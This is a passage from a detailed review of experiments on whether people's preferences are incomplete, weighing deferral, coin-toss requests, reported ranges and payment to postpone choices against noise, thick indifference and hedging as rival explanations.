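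The extra contradictions came mainly from people who described themselves as indecisive. At the end of each session, participants rated statements such as "It is hard for me to come to a decision". The following table shows the share of participants with no contradictions, overall and among the thirds with the lowest and highest indecisiveness scores.

| Participants | Forced choice | Free choice |
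|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 57% | 71% |
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

Being forced to choose made almost no difference to decisive people and a large difference to indecisive ones, as Luce and Raiffa's warning would lead one to expect. However, people answered the questionnaire after making their choices, so an hour of being forced to choose, or of being allowed not to, may have affected how they described themselves.

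The gap between the groups also narrowed during the session. In the forced-choice group, the odds that a choice conflicted with the rest of a person's choices fell by about 5 per cent with each new menu, while the free-choice group showed no clear change. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues ignored everyone's first five choices, the gap fell from 14 percentage points to 8. They suggest that people forced to choose work out what they want by thinking about it, without new information. A person whose preferences are really incomplete could improve in the same way by settling on one exchange rate between brand and features and sticking to it, as Danan's argument recommends. In either case, part of the inconsistency comes from the choice being unfamiliar, and a longer experiment would probably find a smaller gap between the groups.

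### Fewer questions, and easier ones

An obvious objection to comparing the two groups is that people who defer at some menus make fewer choices, so they have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Someone who defers at every menu but one is perfectly consistent whatever they choose there. Eight people in the free-choice group chose from at most two menus.

For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose everyone has a 2.1 per cent chance of a slip at each menu, and every slip produces a contradiction. About 57 per cent of people who make 26 choices will have no contradictions, as in the forced-choice group. Among people who defer at 12 menus and so make only 14 choices, the figure will be about 74 per cent. If a third of the free-choice group deferred this often, about 63 per cent of the whole group would have no contradictions, even though nobody was choosing more carefully. Fewer opportunities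 for contradiction could therefore account for 6 of the 14 percentage points between the groups.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this with a measure that the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1991. For each person in the free-choice group, they simulated random choices from the menus at which that person had made a choice, and recorded how often the simulated choices were consistent. The average was about 10 per cent. Under forced choice it was practically zero, because someone choosing at random from all 26 menus has less than one chance in two billion of being consistent. Subtracting these chance rates from each group's success rate leaves 0.609 for free choice and 0.570 for forced choice.

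The correction reduces the gap from 14 points to 4. With groups of this size, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the corrected gap could easily be chance. The correction may be too large, because it subtracts the success rate of random choosers, while real participants were far from random and gained less from skipping menus than a random chooser would. The corrected gap is still in the predicted direction, but it is much weaker evidence than the uncorrected comparison of 57 with 71 per cent.

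The correction also leaves out half of the objection, which is that people skip the menus they find hard. Every menu is equally hard for a simulated random chooser, so the simulations cannot show how much people gain by avoiding the menus where they are most likely to make mistakes.

Someone with complete preferences would gain in the same way from being allowed to skip questions. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person who follows a complete ranking imperfectly chooses the worse of two options 38 per cent of the time when the options are half a point apart, and 5 per cent of the time when they are three points apart. If they must answer ten questions of each kind, they choose wrongly about 4.3 times out of 20, or 21 per cent of the time. Skipping ten pairs at random leaves their error rate at 21 per cent, but skipping the ten close pairs lowers it to 5 per cent. Noise near indifference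 therefore predicts that free choice will look more consistent than forced choice, provided people can tell which pairs are close. It also predicts the results in the table if indecisive people simply make more mistakes and know it.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues offer some evidence that the deferrals followed a pattern. They considered a model in which a person has a ranking with gaps, chooses when one option on the menu is better than all the others, and defers when none is. One participant, for example, preferred each of two headsets to two others but deferred when offered the two favourites together, and again when offered all four. The model fitted 81 per cent of the people who deferred better than a complete ranking did, and fitted 30 per cent of them perfectly. The perfect fits are more informative than the comparison with a complete ranking, which counts every deferral as a mistake for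 the complete ranking. A complete ranking would therefore also fit worse for someone who chooses noisily and skips close calls.

In the first headset experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded 58 people from the free-choice group because they had deferred when only one headset was on offer, which made their other deferrals hard to interpret. The main results were statistically stronger with these people included, but people who defer that readily also have the most to gain from making fewer choices.

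In another experiment at the University of Alicante, people chose between pairs of gambles. The researchers assigned them to either a forced-choice group or a free-choice group, whose members could defer. Participants who deferred had fewer cycles than those who never deferred and fewer than the forced-choice group, but the free-choice group as a whole was not significantly more consistent than the forced-choice group. Only the comparison of whole groups is free of selection between people, because members of the free-choice group decided for themselves whether to defer. These results are what one would expect if the option to defer mainly changed who answered which questions.

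### Leaving a question out

Asking the same person the same questions both ways avoids part of this problem, but the experimenter needs a way to reward honest answers from people who say they cannot rank two options. If the experimenter gives such a person one of the options at random, saying "I don't know" amounts to choosing a lottery over the two. The cautious hedger would choose this lottery deliberately, even with a complete ranking of lotteries.

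Nielsen and Rigotti avoid this difficulty in their word-of-the-day experiment by never paying people for the question they answered. They told participants that a computer would learn from their replies which gambles they liked, then pay them according to what it predicted they would prefer in another decision. Participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say that they did not know how they ranked them, in which case the computer ignored the question. Saying they did not know did not earn them a lottery, and guessing could only give the computer misleading information. In one version, the computer used the replies to estimate how much each person disliked risk, then predicted whether they would prefer a gamble paying $14 or $2, depending on the word, to one paying $9 or $5.

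This makes it safe to admit a gap, but the reward for doing so is weak, because one doubtful answer among 50 will hardly change the computer's estimate. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that someone with odd beliefs about the computer might gain by answering untruthfully. They tried two quite different methods of turning answers into payments and got nearly identical results, which suggests that few people were answering strategically. When they described the estimation method in detail to 166 further participants, 31 per cent reported a gap, compared with 41 per cent of those who could choose whether to read the details. The difference may be due to chance, but technical explanations may also discourage people from saying "I don't know".

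Of the 639 participants, 39 per cent left at least one pair unranked. Unranked pairs made up about 3 per cent of all comparisons, and participants who left any averaged 3.3 out of 50, with a maximum of 17. Most participants could therefore answer almost every question about simple gambles, but they were willing to leave a pair unranked when they needed to. In a separate test with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs or wrote them as complicated sums, and 76 per cent of participants said at least once that they did not know.

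The version with stated odds indicated that most of these gaps come from tastes, but unsettled beliefs may add a few. Among people who put the chance of a verb near one half, those unsure of that figure left 3 per cent of pairs unranked, compared with 2 per cent among those told the odds. People who put the chance near one third showed no such difference, and people who gave a wide range of probabilities were no more likely to report a gap than those who gave a narrow one.

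Each participant also answered the same 50 questions under forced choice, either before or after the free part. Nielsen and Rigotti could check for cycles because participants compared every gamble with the same two reference gambles, and compared the reference gambles with each other. Cycles affected 4.0 per cent of forced choices, against 1.7 per cent of the strict rankings in the free part. Including ties creates more ways to be inconsistent and raises the free part's rate to 3.3 per cent, which makes the difference much smaller, though still statistically significant.

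These figures are rates per choice, which corrects for the number of questions people skipped but not for how hard those questions were. The same people answered both ways, so their answers can be compared directly. Of the inconsistent sets of forced choices, 29 per cent included a pair that the person had called tied or unranked in the free part, and the rest involved only pairs the person had ranked. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that ties and unranked pairs can explain about a third of the violations. But 22 per cent of the consistent sets also included a tied or unranked pair, so removing every set with one would lower the rate of inconsistency under forced choice only from 4.0 to roughly 3.7 per cent.

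The pairs people declined cannot explain the remaining difference between 3.7 per cent and 1.7 per cent. Doubt may come and go. In the free part, a person can leave out a question when they feel unsure, but the pairs they mark as unranked on one occasion are not necessarily the ones they will find difficult on another. If so, even a comparison within the same person removes only some of the selection. The extra answers may also slow people down and make them think more carefully, or the two ways of paying may have different effects. None of these explanations requires a lasting gap in the person's preferences.

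### Where the 98 per cent comes from

Nielsen and Rigotti also report evidence of incomplete preferences in up to 98 per cent of participants. When forced to choose, participants went against 14 per cent of the strict rankings they had given in the free part, and 95 per cent of participants did so at least once. Adding those who never reversed a ranking but did report a gap brings the total to 98 per cent.

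Nearly all participants (98 per cent) answered at least one question inconsistently, mostly because each had so many opportunities to do so. A typical participant strictly ranked about 45 pairs of different gambles. Someone with complete preferences who reversed each ranking with a probability of 14 per cent would have a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one reversal. Even at 6.5 per cent, the chance would be 95 per cent. Ordinary slips would therefore also lead nearly everyone to be inconsistent at least once.

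Comparing the questions gives a better argument for hidden gaps. The pairs that more people left unranked in the free part were also the pairs on which more people reversed their rankings, with correlations of 0.83 for one reference gamble and 0.80 for the other. Nielsen and Rigotti take this to mean that people have gaps they are not aware of. The correlations do show that some questions are harder than others, and that harder questions lead more people to leave pairs unranked and to reverse their rankings. But people with complete rankings who choose with some noise would also reverse their rankings of close pairs, and they may well say that they do not know how to rank them. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that they cannot distinguish gaps from stochastic choice in these reversals.

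### Practice without pressure

*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) examines whether practice makes choices more consistent even when people aren't forced to choose. In the experiment, 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn saw the same 15 menus of gambles five times, without feedback. They could decline to choose from a menu, but would lose 50 pence or cents if the computer later drew that decision for payment. The first and last rounds presented the menus in the same order, so a change in order cannot explain any improvement between them.

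The share of people who made a choice from every menu and whose choices fitted a complete ranking without ties rose from 34 per cent in the first round to 57.5 per cent in the last. The share whose choices between pairs were intransitive fell from 25 to 12 per cent, and the average time per decision from about 21 seconds to 8.

The selection objection is weak here because people did not become more consistent by skipping more of the hard menus. They declined to choose between 95 and 100 times in every round, or about 2 per cent of decisions. The share of consistent people rises by about 23 points if declined menus count as failures, as they do in the figures above, and from 39 to 68.5 per cent if only the choices people made count. But there was no forced-choice group, so Dohmen and Gerasimou cannot say whether people who had to choose would have improved more or less.

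The steady number of deferrals also makes it harder to attribute the early inconsistency to gaps in their rankings that people later filled, because they should then have deferred less often as they went on. Costa-Gomes and colleagues likewise found that people deferred about as often at later menus as at earlier ones. Dohmen and Gerasimou suggest that the remaining deferrals reflect pairs that some people consider impossible to rank, however long they think. But about 40 per cent of all deferrals came from a single pair of gambles with low payoffs and awkward probabilities such as 62.5 per cent, so some people may have deferred because they didn't want to do the arithmetic.

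If people have a complete ranking and make fewer mistakes in following it as they practise, that would explain both the growing consistency and the steady deferrals. A simple rule, such as taking the gamble least likely to pay nothing, would also explain both. People who use such a rule become quicker and more consistent without learning anything about what they want. In the December 2025 revision of *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), Dohmen and Gerasimou describe these participants as having "converged to utility-maximizing behaviour", which fits either explanation.

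The researchers also tested how much of the variation indifference could explain. If a person chose x from a menu in some rounds and y in others, the researchers treated both as acceptable and checked whether all the person's choices then fitted one complete ranking with ties. Over all 75 decisions, the choices of 80 people did. Of these, 34 needed no ties, so indifference can account for the varying choices of the other 46, or 15 per cent of all participants. The remaining 228 people, or 74 per cent, fitted no complete ranking even with ties.

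This method can err in both directions. If a person with strict preferences slips once, they look indifferent, and that false tie may then conflict with the rest of their choices. To reduce the effect of early mistakes, Dohmen and Gerasimou repeated the check with only the last two rounds. Many more people (135) then fitted a complete ranking, and only 27 of them needed ties to do so.

Finally, Dohmen and Gerasimou asked people which gamble they now preferred in each pair where their first and last choices had differed, without revealing which choice had come first. On average across these pairs, 71 per cent of answers matched the last choice and 25.5 per cent matched the first. The answers did not affect payment, and people may have remembered their recent choices better than their early ones. But participants could also answer that they did not know which gamble they preferred, and only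 3.5 per cent of answers were of this kind.

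## Telling an unranked pair from indifference

A single choice of job A over job B cannot show whether the person has ranked them. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, explains that choosing one option over another reveals a judgement that the first is at least as good as the second only if the person's preferences are complete. An observer testing for completeness cannot assume that they are.

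Offering to toss a coin for the person doesn't distinguish indifference from indecision either. Someone indifferent between the jobs has no reason to refuse, someone undecided may be relieved to accept, and the cautious hedger would rather have a lottery over the jobs than either job for certain.

An observer can learn more by repeating the offer while improving one of the jobs. Suppose the distant employer raises both of its scores in half-point steps, starting from a clearly inferior offer, and the person can ask for a coin toss at any step. Someone with a single weight would ask for one at no more than one step, because they would reject the distant job at every step below the tie and choose it at every step above. The undecided person in the job example cannot rank the jobs over a band 3.6 points wide, so they might ask for a coin toss seven times in a row. Each improvement within the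 band sweetens the distant job without settling the choice, so experimenters look for requests for a coin toss over a range of steps, not just at one.

### Asking for a range

Research on what economists call preference imprecision also relies on ranges. Halevy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Butler and Loomes (2007) asked people for a range of sure sums and a range of winning chances that matched each of two gambles, then compared the ranges with repeated choices between the gambles. Halevy and colleagues credit Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) with first using lists that let people mark out a range by mixing the two options.

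Ranges of this kind may help explain preference reversals, in which a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they turned down. Suppose any price from £5 to £9 seems reasonable for one gamble, and any price from £6 to £8 for another. The person might price them at £6 and £7, then choose the gamble they priced at £6. Consistent with this, Butler (2000) found that reversals were more common when people's preferences were weak.

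Neither Butler and Loomes nor Cubitt and colleagues paid people according to the ranges they gave, so those ranges are still poor evidence of gaps in people's rankings. Someone with a complete ranking who knows they apply it imperfectly might give a wide range out of modesty.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used a real coin toss. Students in Maastricht saw a table with 21 rows, each offering a draw from one of two urns of 100 red and black balls. Urn A held 100 red balls in the top row, 95 in the next, and so on down to none. Urn B was the same in every row, and only a colleague who took no other part in the experiment knew how many of its balls were red. Each student named a colour and won €15 if a ball of that colour was drawn. In every row they could choose Urn A, Urn B, or a middle option labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns",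 which left the choice to a fair random device. One row, selected at random, counted for payment.

Suppose a student who bets on red thinks the chance of drawing red from Urn B is somewhere between 33 and 47 per cent. Under Bewley's theory, they prefer Urn A when its chance of red is above 47 per cent and Urn B when Urn A's chance is below 33 per cent. They cannot rank the urns in the rows where Urn A offers 35, 40 or 45 per cent, and might ask for a coin toss in all three. But a student with a single estimate, such as 40 per cent, is indifferent in at most one row. The same is true of a student who dislikes unknown odds and values Urn B by its worst case, or by some fixed average of its worst and best cases, because each method reduces Urn B to a single number.

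Cettolin and Riedl found that 48 per cent of the students chose the middle option more than once, and more than 35 per cent chose it at least three times. These choices clustered around the rows where Urn A offered 40 to 50 per cent, and 83 per cent of the students who chose the middle option more than once did so in consecutive rows. One further experiment replaced Urn B with a sure €7.50, and another raised Urn B's prize to €20.

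| Alternative to Urn A, which paid €15 | Students analysed | Chose the middle option more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown urn paying €15 | 35 | 48% |
| Sure payment of €7.50 | 40 | 10% |
| Unknown urn paying €20 | 38 | About 60% |

The samples are small, and with 35 students, a share of 48 per cent has a margin of error of about 17 points. Cettolin and Riedl also dropped 20 of the original 55 students for choices such as taking the unknown urn over a certain win, though they report similar results with everyone included. The journal version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), also concludes that about half of participants fit a variant of Bewley's theory of incomplete preferences.

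The higher prize provides a check on this interpretation. If money matters in proportion to its amount, an urn that pays €20 with a chance between 33 and 47 per cent is worth as much as one that pays €15 with a chance between 44 and 63 per cent. The unranked rows should therefore move up the table and increase from three to four. Significantly more students chose the middle option when Urn A offered 55 or 60 per cent, so the rows did move up. But a single tie at 40 per cent would also have moved, to 53 per cent, so the shift does not distinguish a gap from indifference. Only an increase in the number of rows could do that. The average number of middle choices per student rose from 2.1 to 2.6, which is about a quarter, while the example predicts a third, and the difference was not statistically significant.

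A student who misjudges probabilities might also choose the middle option repeatedly. In prospect theory, people act on decision weights instead of probabilities, and these weights can be so flat in the middle of the scale that a 40 per cent chance counts for almost as much as 45 per cent. Cettolin and Riedl estimated each student's weights from their valuations of 33 other gambles, using the formula

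w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ).

The weights equal the probabilities at γ = 1 and become flatter as γ falls. Cettolin and Riedl calculated that γ would have to be 0.2 or less for neighbouring rows to differ by only about one percentage point in weight. The 17 students who chose the middle option repeatedly had an average γ of 0.39, and only 3 of them were at or below 0.2. However, at γ = 0.39 the step from 40 to 45 per cent still changes the weight by only about two points. The argument therefore depends on students noticing a difference of two points but not one, which is a fine distinction. The version with the sure payment is more convincing, because flat weights would have produced a range of ties there too.

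### Differences too small to notice

Even someone who can compare every option may fail to notice small differences. In 1956, Duncan Luce described a row of coffee cups, the first without sugar and each of the others with slightly more than the one before. A drinker might be indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but not between the first and the last. Economists call such indifference thick, meaning that it survives small improvements. Thick indifference explains repeated coin tosses more simply than incomplete preferences do, because the person has one utility function and a limited ability to tell nearby values apart.

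In its basic form, a person prefers x to y if and only if

u(x) > u(y) + t,

where t is the smallest difference they can notice. Thick indifference can pass the usual sweetening test. Suppose t is 1 point and A is worth 0.8 points less than B. The person notices no difference between the two jobs. A sweetening of 1.2 points makes A+ noticeably better than A, but only 0.4 points better than B, so the person still has no preference between A+ and B.

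Two successive sweetenings are enough to separate the explanations. If A+ is noticeably better than A, and A++ is noticeably better than A+, then A and A++ are more than 2t apart, so at least one of them must be more than t from B and therefore noticeably different from it. A person with a gap in their preferences may be unable to rank either one against B, as the run of half-point raises in the job example shows.

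Applying this test to the urns somewhat weakens the evidence for gaps. A student who would always rather draw from an urn with 45 winning balls than one with 40 has a threshold below five balls, and so could be indifferent in two neighbouring rows but not in three. Thick indifference can therefore explain why some students chose the middle option twice, but not why just over 35 per cent chose it at least three times, unless the threshold is larger for comparisons with an unknown urn. The sure-payment experiment cannot rule this out, because it only shows that the threshold is small when both options have known odds.

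It is also unclear whether ranges are always so rare when people know the odds. *The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) cites an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which people could randomize in lists that compared gambles with sure payments. More than 70 per cent did so in two or more rows. Cettolin and Riedl's sure payment was exactly half the prize, which may have made the 50 per cent row an unusually obvious place to stop.

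Duffy and Smith tested thick indifference by asking 113 people to choose the longer of two lines. They told participants that one line was always longer. The longer line was 240 pixels long, and the other was between 1 and 30 pixels shorter. Participants earned 33 cents for each pixel above 210 in the line they chose. They judged each of 12 pairs five times with a forced choice and five times with the option of a coin toss.

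Participants asked for the coin toss over a wide range of differences in length. They did so in 19 per cent of trials when the lines differed by one pixel, 15 per cent at five pixels, 11 per cent at 11 pixels and 2 per cent at 30 pixels, where the shorter line paid nothing. In 518 cases, a participant asked for a toss at least once in their five judgements of the same pair, but in only three of these did they ask all five times.

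This pattern contradicts a fixed threshold, which would produce either five coin tosses or none. It also contradicts a fixed gap in the preferences of someone who always tosses a coin when they cannot rank two options. Requests for a coin toss are therefore another form of stochastic choice, and researchers who present each row only once can mistake noise for a range of unranked pairs. Suppose every student in the urn experiment had a 30 per cent chance of choosing the middle option in each of five rows near their tie. About 47 per cent would choose it more than once, almost exactly the share that Cettolin and Riedl found.

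However, if the chance of choosing the middle option were independent from row to row, only about 16 per cent of students would choose it three or more times, less than half the actual share. Only 38 per cent of those who chose it repeatedly would do so in consecutive rows, compared with 83 per cent in the experiment. The unbroken runs are therefore better evidence of a range than the number of students who chose the middle option twice. They are still not conclusive, because students could see all 21 rows at once and may have filled in a neat block.

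### Ruling out hedgers

Students who asked for a coin toss may also have wanted it for its own sake. Adeney reports that the behaviour of about 16 per cent of participants in the published version of the urn study fits both incomplete preferences and a preference for randomizing. Some theories of ambiguity aversion allow people to prefer a mixture of a known and an unknown gamble to either one alone, and a complete ranking that includes this preference can produce a range of coin tosses. Cettolin and Riedl also measured what people would pay for the toss. Halevy and colleagues instead worked out the widest ranges that people with complete preferences and a taste for mixtures could report, then looked for people who went beyond them.

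In one experiment, 218 students at the University of Toronto bet on which of two shapes was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone prefers winning to losing, so unsettled beliefs about the shapes could make the bets hard to rank, but unsettled tastes could not. In each of 12 rounds, students answered three questions about one pair of shapes. One question asked what chance of winning would make an ordinary lottery as good as a bet on the left shape, and another asked the same about the right shape. Students could answer each with a single number or a range. A computer then drew a lottery at random. Students received the lottery if its chance of winning was above their range, the bet if it was below, and the result of a coin toss between them if it was inside. The remaining question asked students to choose between the two bets or mix them in any proportion.

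A student with one settled belief gives two single numbers that add up to 100 per cent. Ranges can reveal more than a taste for mixtures. If a student answers "45 to 55 per cent" for both shapes, then at 55 per cent they have accepted a coin toss between the lottery and the bet on the left shape when they could have had the lottery for certain. If their preferences are complete, they must consider this toss at least as good as the lottery, and the same holds for a toss between the lottery and the bet on the right shape.

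A student with a taste for mixtures must then also accept an even mixture of the two tosses. This mixture gives them the lottery half the time and each bet a quarter of the time. Exactly one of the shapes is larger, so a bet on a shape picked at random wins half the time whatever the student believes. The mixture's chance of winning is therefore

½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.525.

The student would have to consider a 52.5 per cent chance of the prize at least as good as a 55 per cent chance, which makes no sense for someone who wants to win. An undecided student avoids this contradiction because they never judged the toss to be at least as good as the lottery. They accepted the toss because they could not rank the bet against the lottery.

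If u(L) and u(R) are the upper ends of the two ranges, the same argument gives the general limit

½ [(u(L) + u(R))/2 + ½] ≥ min{u(L), u(R)}.

A student must stay within that limit if their preferences are complete, favour mixtures and a higher chance of winning, and satisfy a weak form of transitivity. Halevy and colleagues add limits that link the ranges to the choice between the bets. A student who bets everything on the right shape has turned down an even mixture with a guaranteed 50 per cent chance of winning, so their range for that shape should not start below 50 per cent. A stricter limit, u(L) + u(R) ≤ 1, applies to most well-known theories in which people use several probability estimates cautiously.

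Students gave two single numbers in 59 per cent of rounds, and their answers in most of these rounds fitted a single settled belief. In the other 41 per cent, they gave at least one range, and the ranges averaged about 27 percentage points wide. In 90 per cent of the rounds with a range, the answers broke the stricter limit or the related limits on the choice between bets, and in 43 per cent they broke the looser limits that allow almost any taste for mixtures. Small slips are unlikely to explain this, because when answers in these rounds broke the general limit above, they missed it by 0.14 on average.

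Counting people gives a less clear result, because each student had 12 opportunities to break a limit. Of the 218 students, 73 per cent broke the looser limits at least once, but only 42 per cent did so in three or more rounds and 19 per cent in five or more. Three of the 12 rounds were easy ones that Halevy and colleagues included to check that students were paying attention, and 104 students got at least one of them wrong. Among those who passed all three checks, the shares in the remaining nine rounds were 62, 30 and 8 per cent. The figures of 42 and 30 per cent are better estimates of how many people repeatedly went beyond what complete preferences allow than the figures of 73 and 62 per cent, which include people who did so only once.

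The limits also help to separate the reasons why students mixed the two bets, which they did in 63 per cent of all rounds. In 32 per cent of these mixed rounds, they valued each bet at exactly 50 per cent, which fits indifference. In another 38 per cent, hedging could explain their answers. In the remaining 30 per cent, their answers broke the looser limits, which Halevy and colleagues attribute to incomplete preferences. The hedging share is a maximum, because an undecided student may happen to give the same answers as a hedger. But the 30 per cent is not a strict minimum for incompleteness, because about 4 percentage points of it come from rounds in which students gave two single numbers and still broke a limit, and some of these answers may be mistakes.

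Comparing two pairs of shapes gives the best evidence against thick indifference. One pair was squares and the other was rectangles with almost the same areas. Students found the larger shape about equally often, 58 per cent of the time for the squares and 55 per cent for the rectangles, so the differences were about equally hard to detect. But rectangles required students to judge two lengths instead of one. Students valued both bets at exactly 50 per cent in half of the rounds with squares and 18 per cent of those with rectangles. They reported a range in 32 per cent of rounds with squares and 54 per cent with rectangles, and broke the looser limits in 19 and 28 per cent respectively. If people were only failing to notice small differences, they should have answered similarly for both pairs. Having to combine two features, as in the choice between interesting work and nearby friends, seems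 to produce indecisiveness where a single feature produces a tie.

The main weakness is that the method assumes students consider each possible lottery separately, and each question separately from the other two. Halevy and colleagues call this assumption isolation. A student who considered all the possible lotteries together would realize that the middle of their range was a better answer than the range itself. For a range 27 points wide, giving the middle instead raises the chance of winning by just under one percentage point if that question counts for payment. Halevy and colleagues point out that undecided students who worked this out would give single numbers, so the method would miss them. The method could also count students as undecided when they weren't, because giving a wide range without much thought barely reduced their chance of winning.

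Halevy and colleagues argue that a version of Bewley's theory describes the ranges better than complete preferences do. If someone thinks the left shape has a chance between a and b of being larger, the chance for the right shape must be between 1 − b and 1 − a, so the four ends average exactly one half, however wide the ranges are. The average was between 0.49 and 0.51 in slightly more than half of the rounds with a range. But a student who answered "about 50 per cent, give or take" for both shapes would also pass this check. Halevy and colleagues also caution that they did not design the experiment to test a particular theory of incomplete preferences.

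If unknown odds leave people undecided and they then pick arbitrarily, their choices should be less consistent than when they know the odds. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, found no such difference. They analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at different prices. Each asset paid out in a different state of the world. One state had a known chance of a third, and the other two had unknown chances adding up to two thirds. The comparison was with a separate experiment of the same design, in which people knew that all three chances were a third.

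Dembo and colleagues measured consistency by how much each person's budgets had to shrink before their choices no longer contradicted each other. A score of 0.9 means that inconsistent choices wasted up to a tenth of the budget. Only 20 of the 154 people had a perfect score, but the distribution of scores was very similar to the distribution when the odds were known.

This is evidence against arbitrary picking, but not necessarily against gaps in preferences. People could avoid guessing which state was more likely by buying equal amounts of the two assets with unknown odds. Someone who always did this would look consistent without having settled beliefs. Complete preferences that allow for several probability estimates also do better here than in the experiment with shapes. Up to 68 per cent of people had a score above 0.9 under the broadest class of these theories, compared with 29 per cent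 under expected utility. The contrast may arise because dividing a budget requires a single answer, whereas Halevy and colleagues let people report a range.

### Taking several options, or none

A coin toss makes indifferent and undecided people behave the same way, so the experimenter has to infer the difference from a pattern of answers. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) lets the two groups respond differently. Participants may choose more than one option from a menu, which suits someone who would be happy with any of them, and in one version they may also avoid choosing.

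*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), an earlier paper from the same project, describes the materials. Participants in St Andrews saw 50 menus of two, three or four options, drawn from six pairs of gift cards worth £20 a pair. The payment rules resembled those of the headset experiments. One menu counted at the end, and participants lost £1.20 if they switched to an option they had not chosen before, or 30p if they had avoided choosing. Since only one of the 50 menus counted, each deferral cost an average of 0.6p. Participants who had chosen every option on that menu received one of them at random, at no cost.

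Whether these answers separate indifference from indecisiveness depends on how people deal with options they can't rank. Someone who would accept any undominated option selects both options in a pair, whether they are tied or unranked. Comparing choices across menus using Eliaz and Ok's condition can sometimes distinguish the two cases, but Gerasimou points out that this separation is not robust, because the same choices always fit another set of preferences in which every tied pair is unranked instead. The ambiguity disappears if people choose only when some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu. They then take both or neither of two tied options whenever both are available, and never take either of two unranked options while the other is on the menu.

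Few people follow any model perfectly over 50 menus, so Gerasimou measures how far each person is from the model that fits them best. Suppose a model predicts that someone will choose the supermarket and bookshop cards from a menu. Choosing exactly those two scores 0, choosing only the supermarket card scores ½, and choosing only a coffee card scores 1. The score for each menu is

1 − (options in both sets) / (options in either set),

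where one set holds the options the person chose and the other holds those the model predicts. A computer adds up the scores over all the menus and searches for the ranking with the lowest total. The ordinary Houtman–Maks index would treat the supermarket card alone as a complete mistake, although the person chose one of the two options that they liked best.

In the figures released in May 2026, complete preferences best explain the choices of 33 per cent of participants, and incomplete preferences those of 22 per cent. The other 45 per cent or so fit neither well. So among people whose choices follow a recognizable ranking, about two in five seem to have gaps in it. Gerasimou also reports that the incomplete rankings often contain both ties and unranked pairs, and that behaviour differs between the two as the theory predicts.

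The comparison may favour incomplete preferences because a ranking can be incomplete in many more ways than it can be complete, which gives incomplete rankings more chances to fit noisy choices by luck. Six options have 4,683 complete rankings, including those with ties, but more than 75,000 incomplete rankings with at least one tie. The 22 per cent figure also combines two models, and an unranked pair is unambiguous only in the model where people decline to choose.

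Ties were common. In an earlier analysis of the forced-choice group, 100 of 138 people were reasonably close to a complete ranking, and 83 per cent of those 100 had at least one tie. An experiment that lets people choose only one option may record some ties as contradictions, which would exaggerate both noise and indecisiveness.

Participants who could avoid choosing did so at 12 per cent of menus with two options, 7 per cent of those with three and 4 per cent of those with four. This falling rate suggests that many of the pairs people could not rank were of options they liked less, where being undecided matters only when nothing better is available. For example, someone with one clear favourite who cannot rank the other five options would defer at 67 per cent of pairs, 50 per cent of threes and 33 per cent of fours. If people had been undecided mainly between their two favourites, deferrals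 should have become more common as menus grew, because a larger menu is more likely to contain both.

The free-choice group was also more consistent in the choices its members made. The choices of 13 per cent of its members fitted a complete ranking perfectly, against 4 per cent in the forced-choice group. But 14 of the 17 perfectly consistent people in the free-choice group had deferred at least once, so skipping the hardest menus may have helped them stay consistent. Gerasimou also ran the free-choice sessions in September 2019 and the forced-choice sessions in January 2020 and September 2021, so differences between the groups of students could have contributed to the result.

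People who could not defer selected every option on 8.5 per cent of menus, compared with 6.9 per cent for people who could. Some of them may have done so when they could not rank a pair, especially since it was free and left the decision to chance. Selecting every option is therefore clearer evidence of indifference when people can also defer. Even then, an undecided person may let the random draw decide rather than pay 30p to defer.

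## Paying to postpone or hand over a hard choice

Someone who pays to postpone a choice seems neither to be indifferent between the options nor to have a clear favourite. An indifferent person might accept a free coin toss, but should not pay to avoid choosing. If they consider jobs A and B equally good, they gain nothing by waiting a week to choose between them, so they should take either one today and keep the money. Someone with a clear favourite should take it.

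In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) used this reasoning to test for gaps in people's rankings. Participants could choose between a lottery and a sure sum of money, or pay a small fee to postpone the choice to a later session. They paid often enough for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Allowing for these gaps did not overturn the usual finding that people dislike risk.

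### What the fee buys

Being undecided is not enough to make postponement worth paying for. Suppose the person in the job example cannot rank A and B today and expects to be just as undecided next week. If they pay to postpone, they will end up with a job they could have taken today without paying the fee, so postponing is worse at every weight they consider reasonable.

A person who expects to settle on a weight during the week does have a reason to wait. Suppose they think the weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. If they choose today, they should take B, which averages 7.5 points against 7.0 for A. If they wait, they can take A whenever the weight comes out above 5/9, where A is ahead by 9w − 5 points. The job they end up with is then worth an average of

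7.5 + ∫ (9w − 5)/0.4 dw ≈ 7.73,

where the integral runs from 5/9 to 0.7. The person should therefore pay up to 0.23 points for the delay.

However, someone who reasons like this has complete preferences. They can rank taking A now, taking B now and waiting, and they can put a price on each. Economists call the value they place on keeping both jobs available a preference for flexibility. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's conclusion depends on the further assumption that people pay for flexibility only when they cannot rank the options. A participant with complete preferences might also have paid, for instance if they expected to know by the next session whether they needed the sure sum for a bill.

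They might also have wanted to choose with a clearer head. In the Boltzmann model, someone with β = 1 who chooses between two options half a point apart loses an average of 0.19 points by sometimes picking the worse one. If a night's sleep raises β to 3, the average loss falls to 0.09 points. The delay is therefore worth up to a tenth of a point to this person, even though they had a complete ranking all along.

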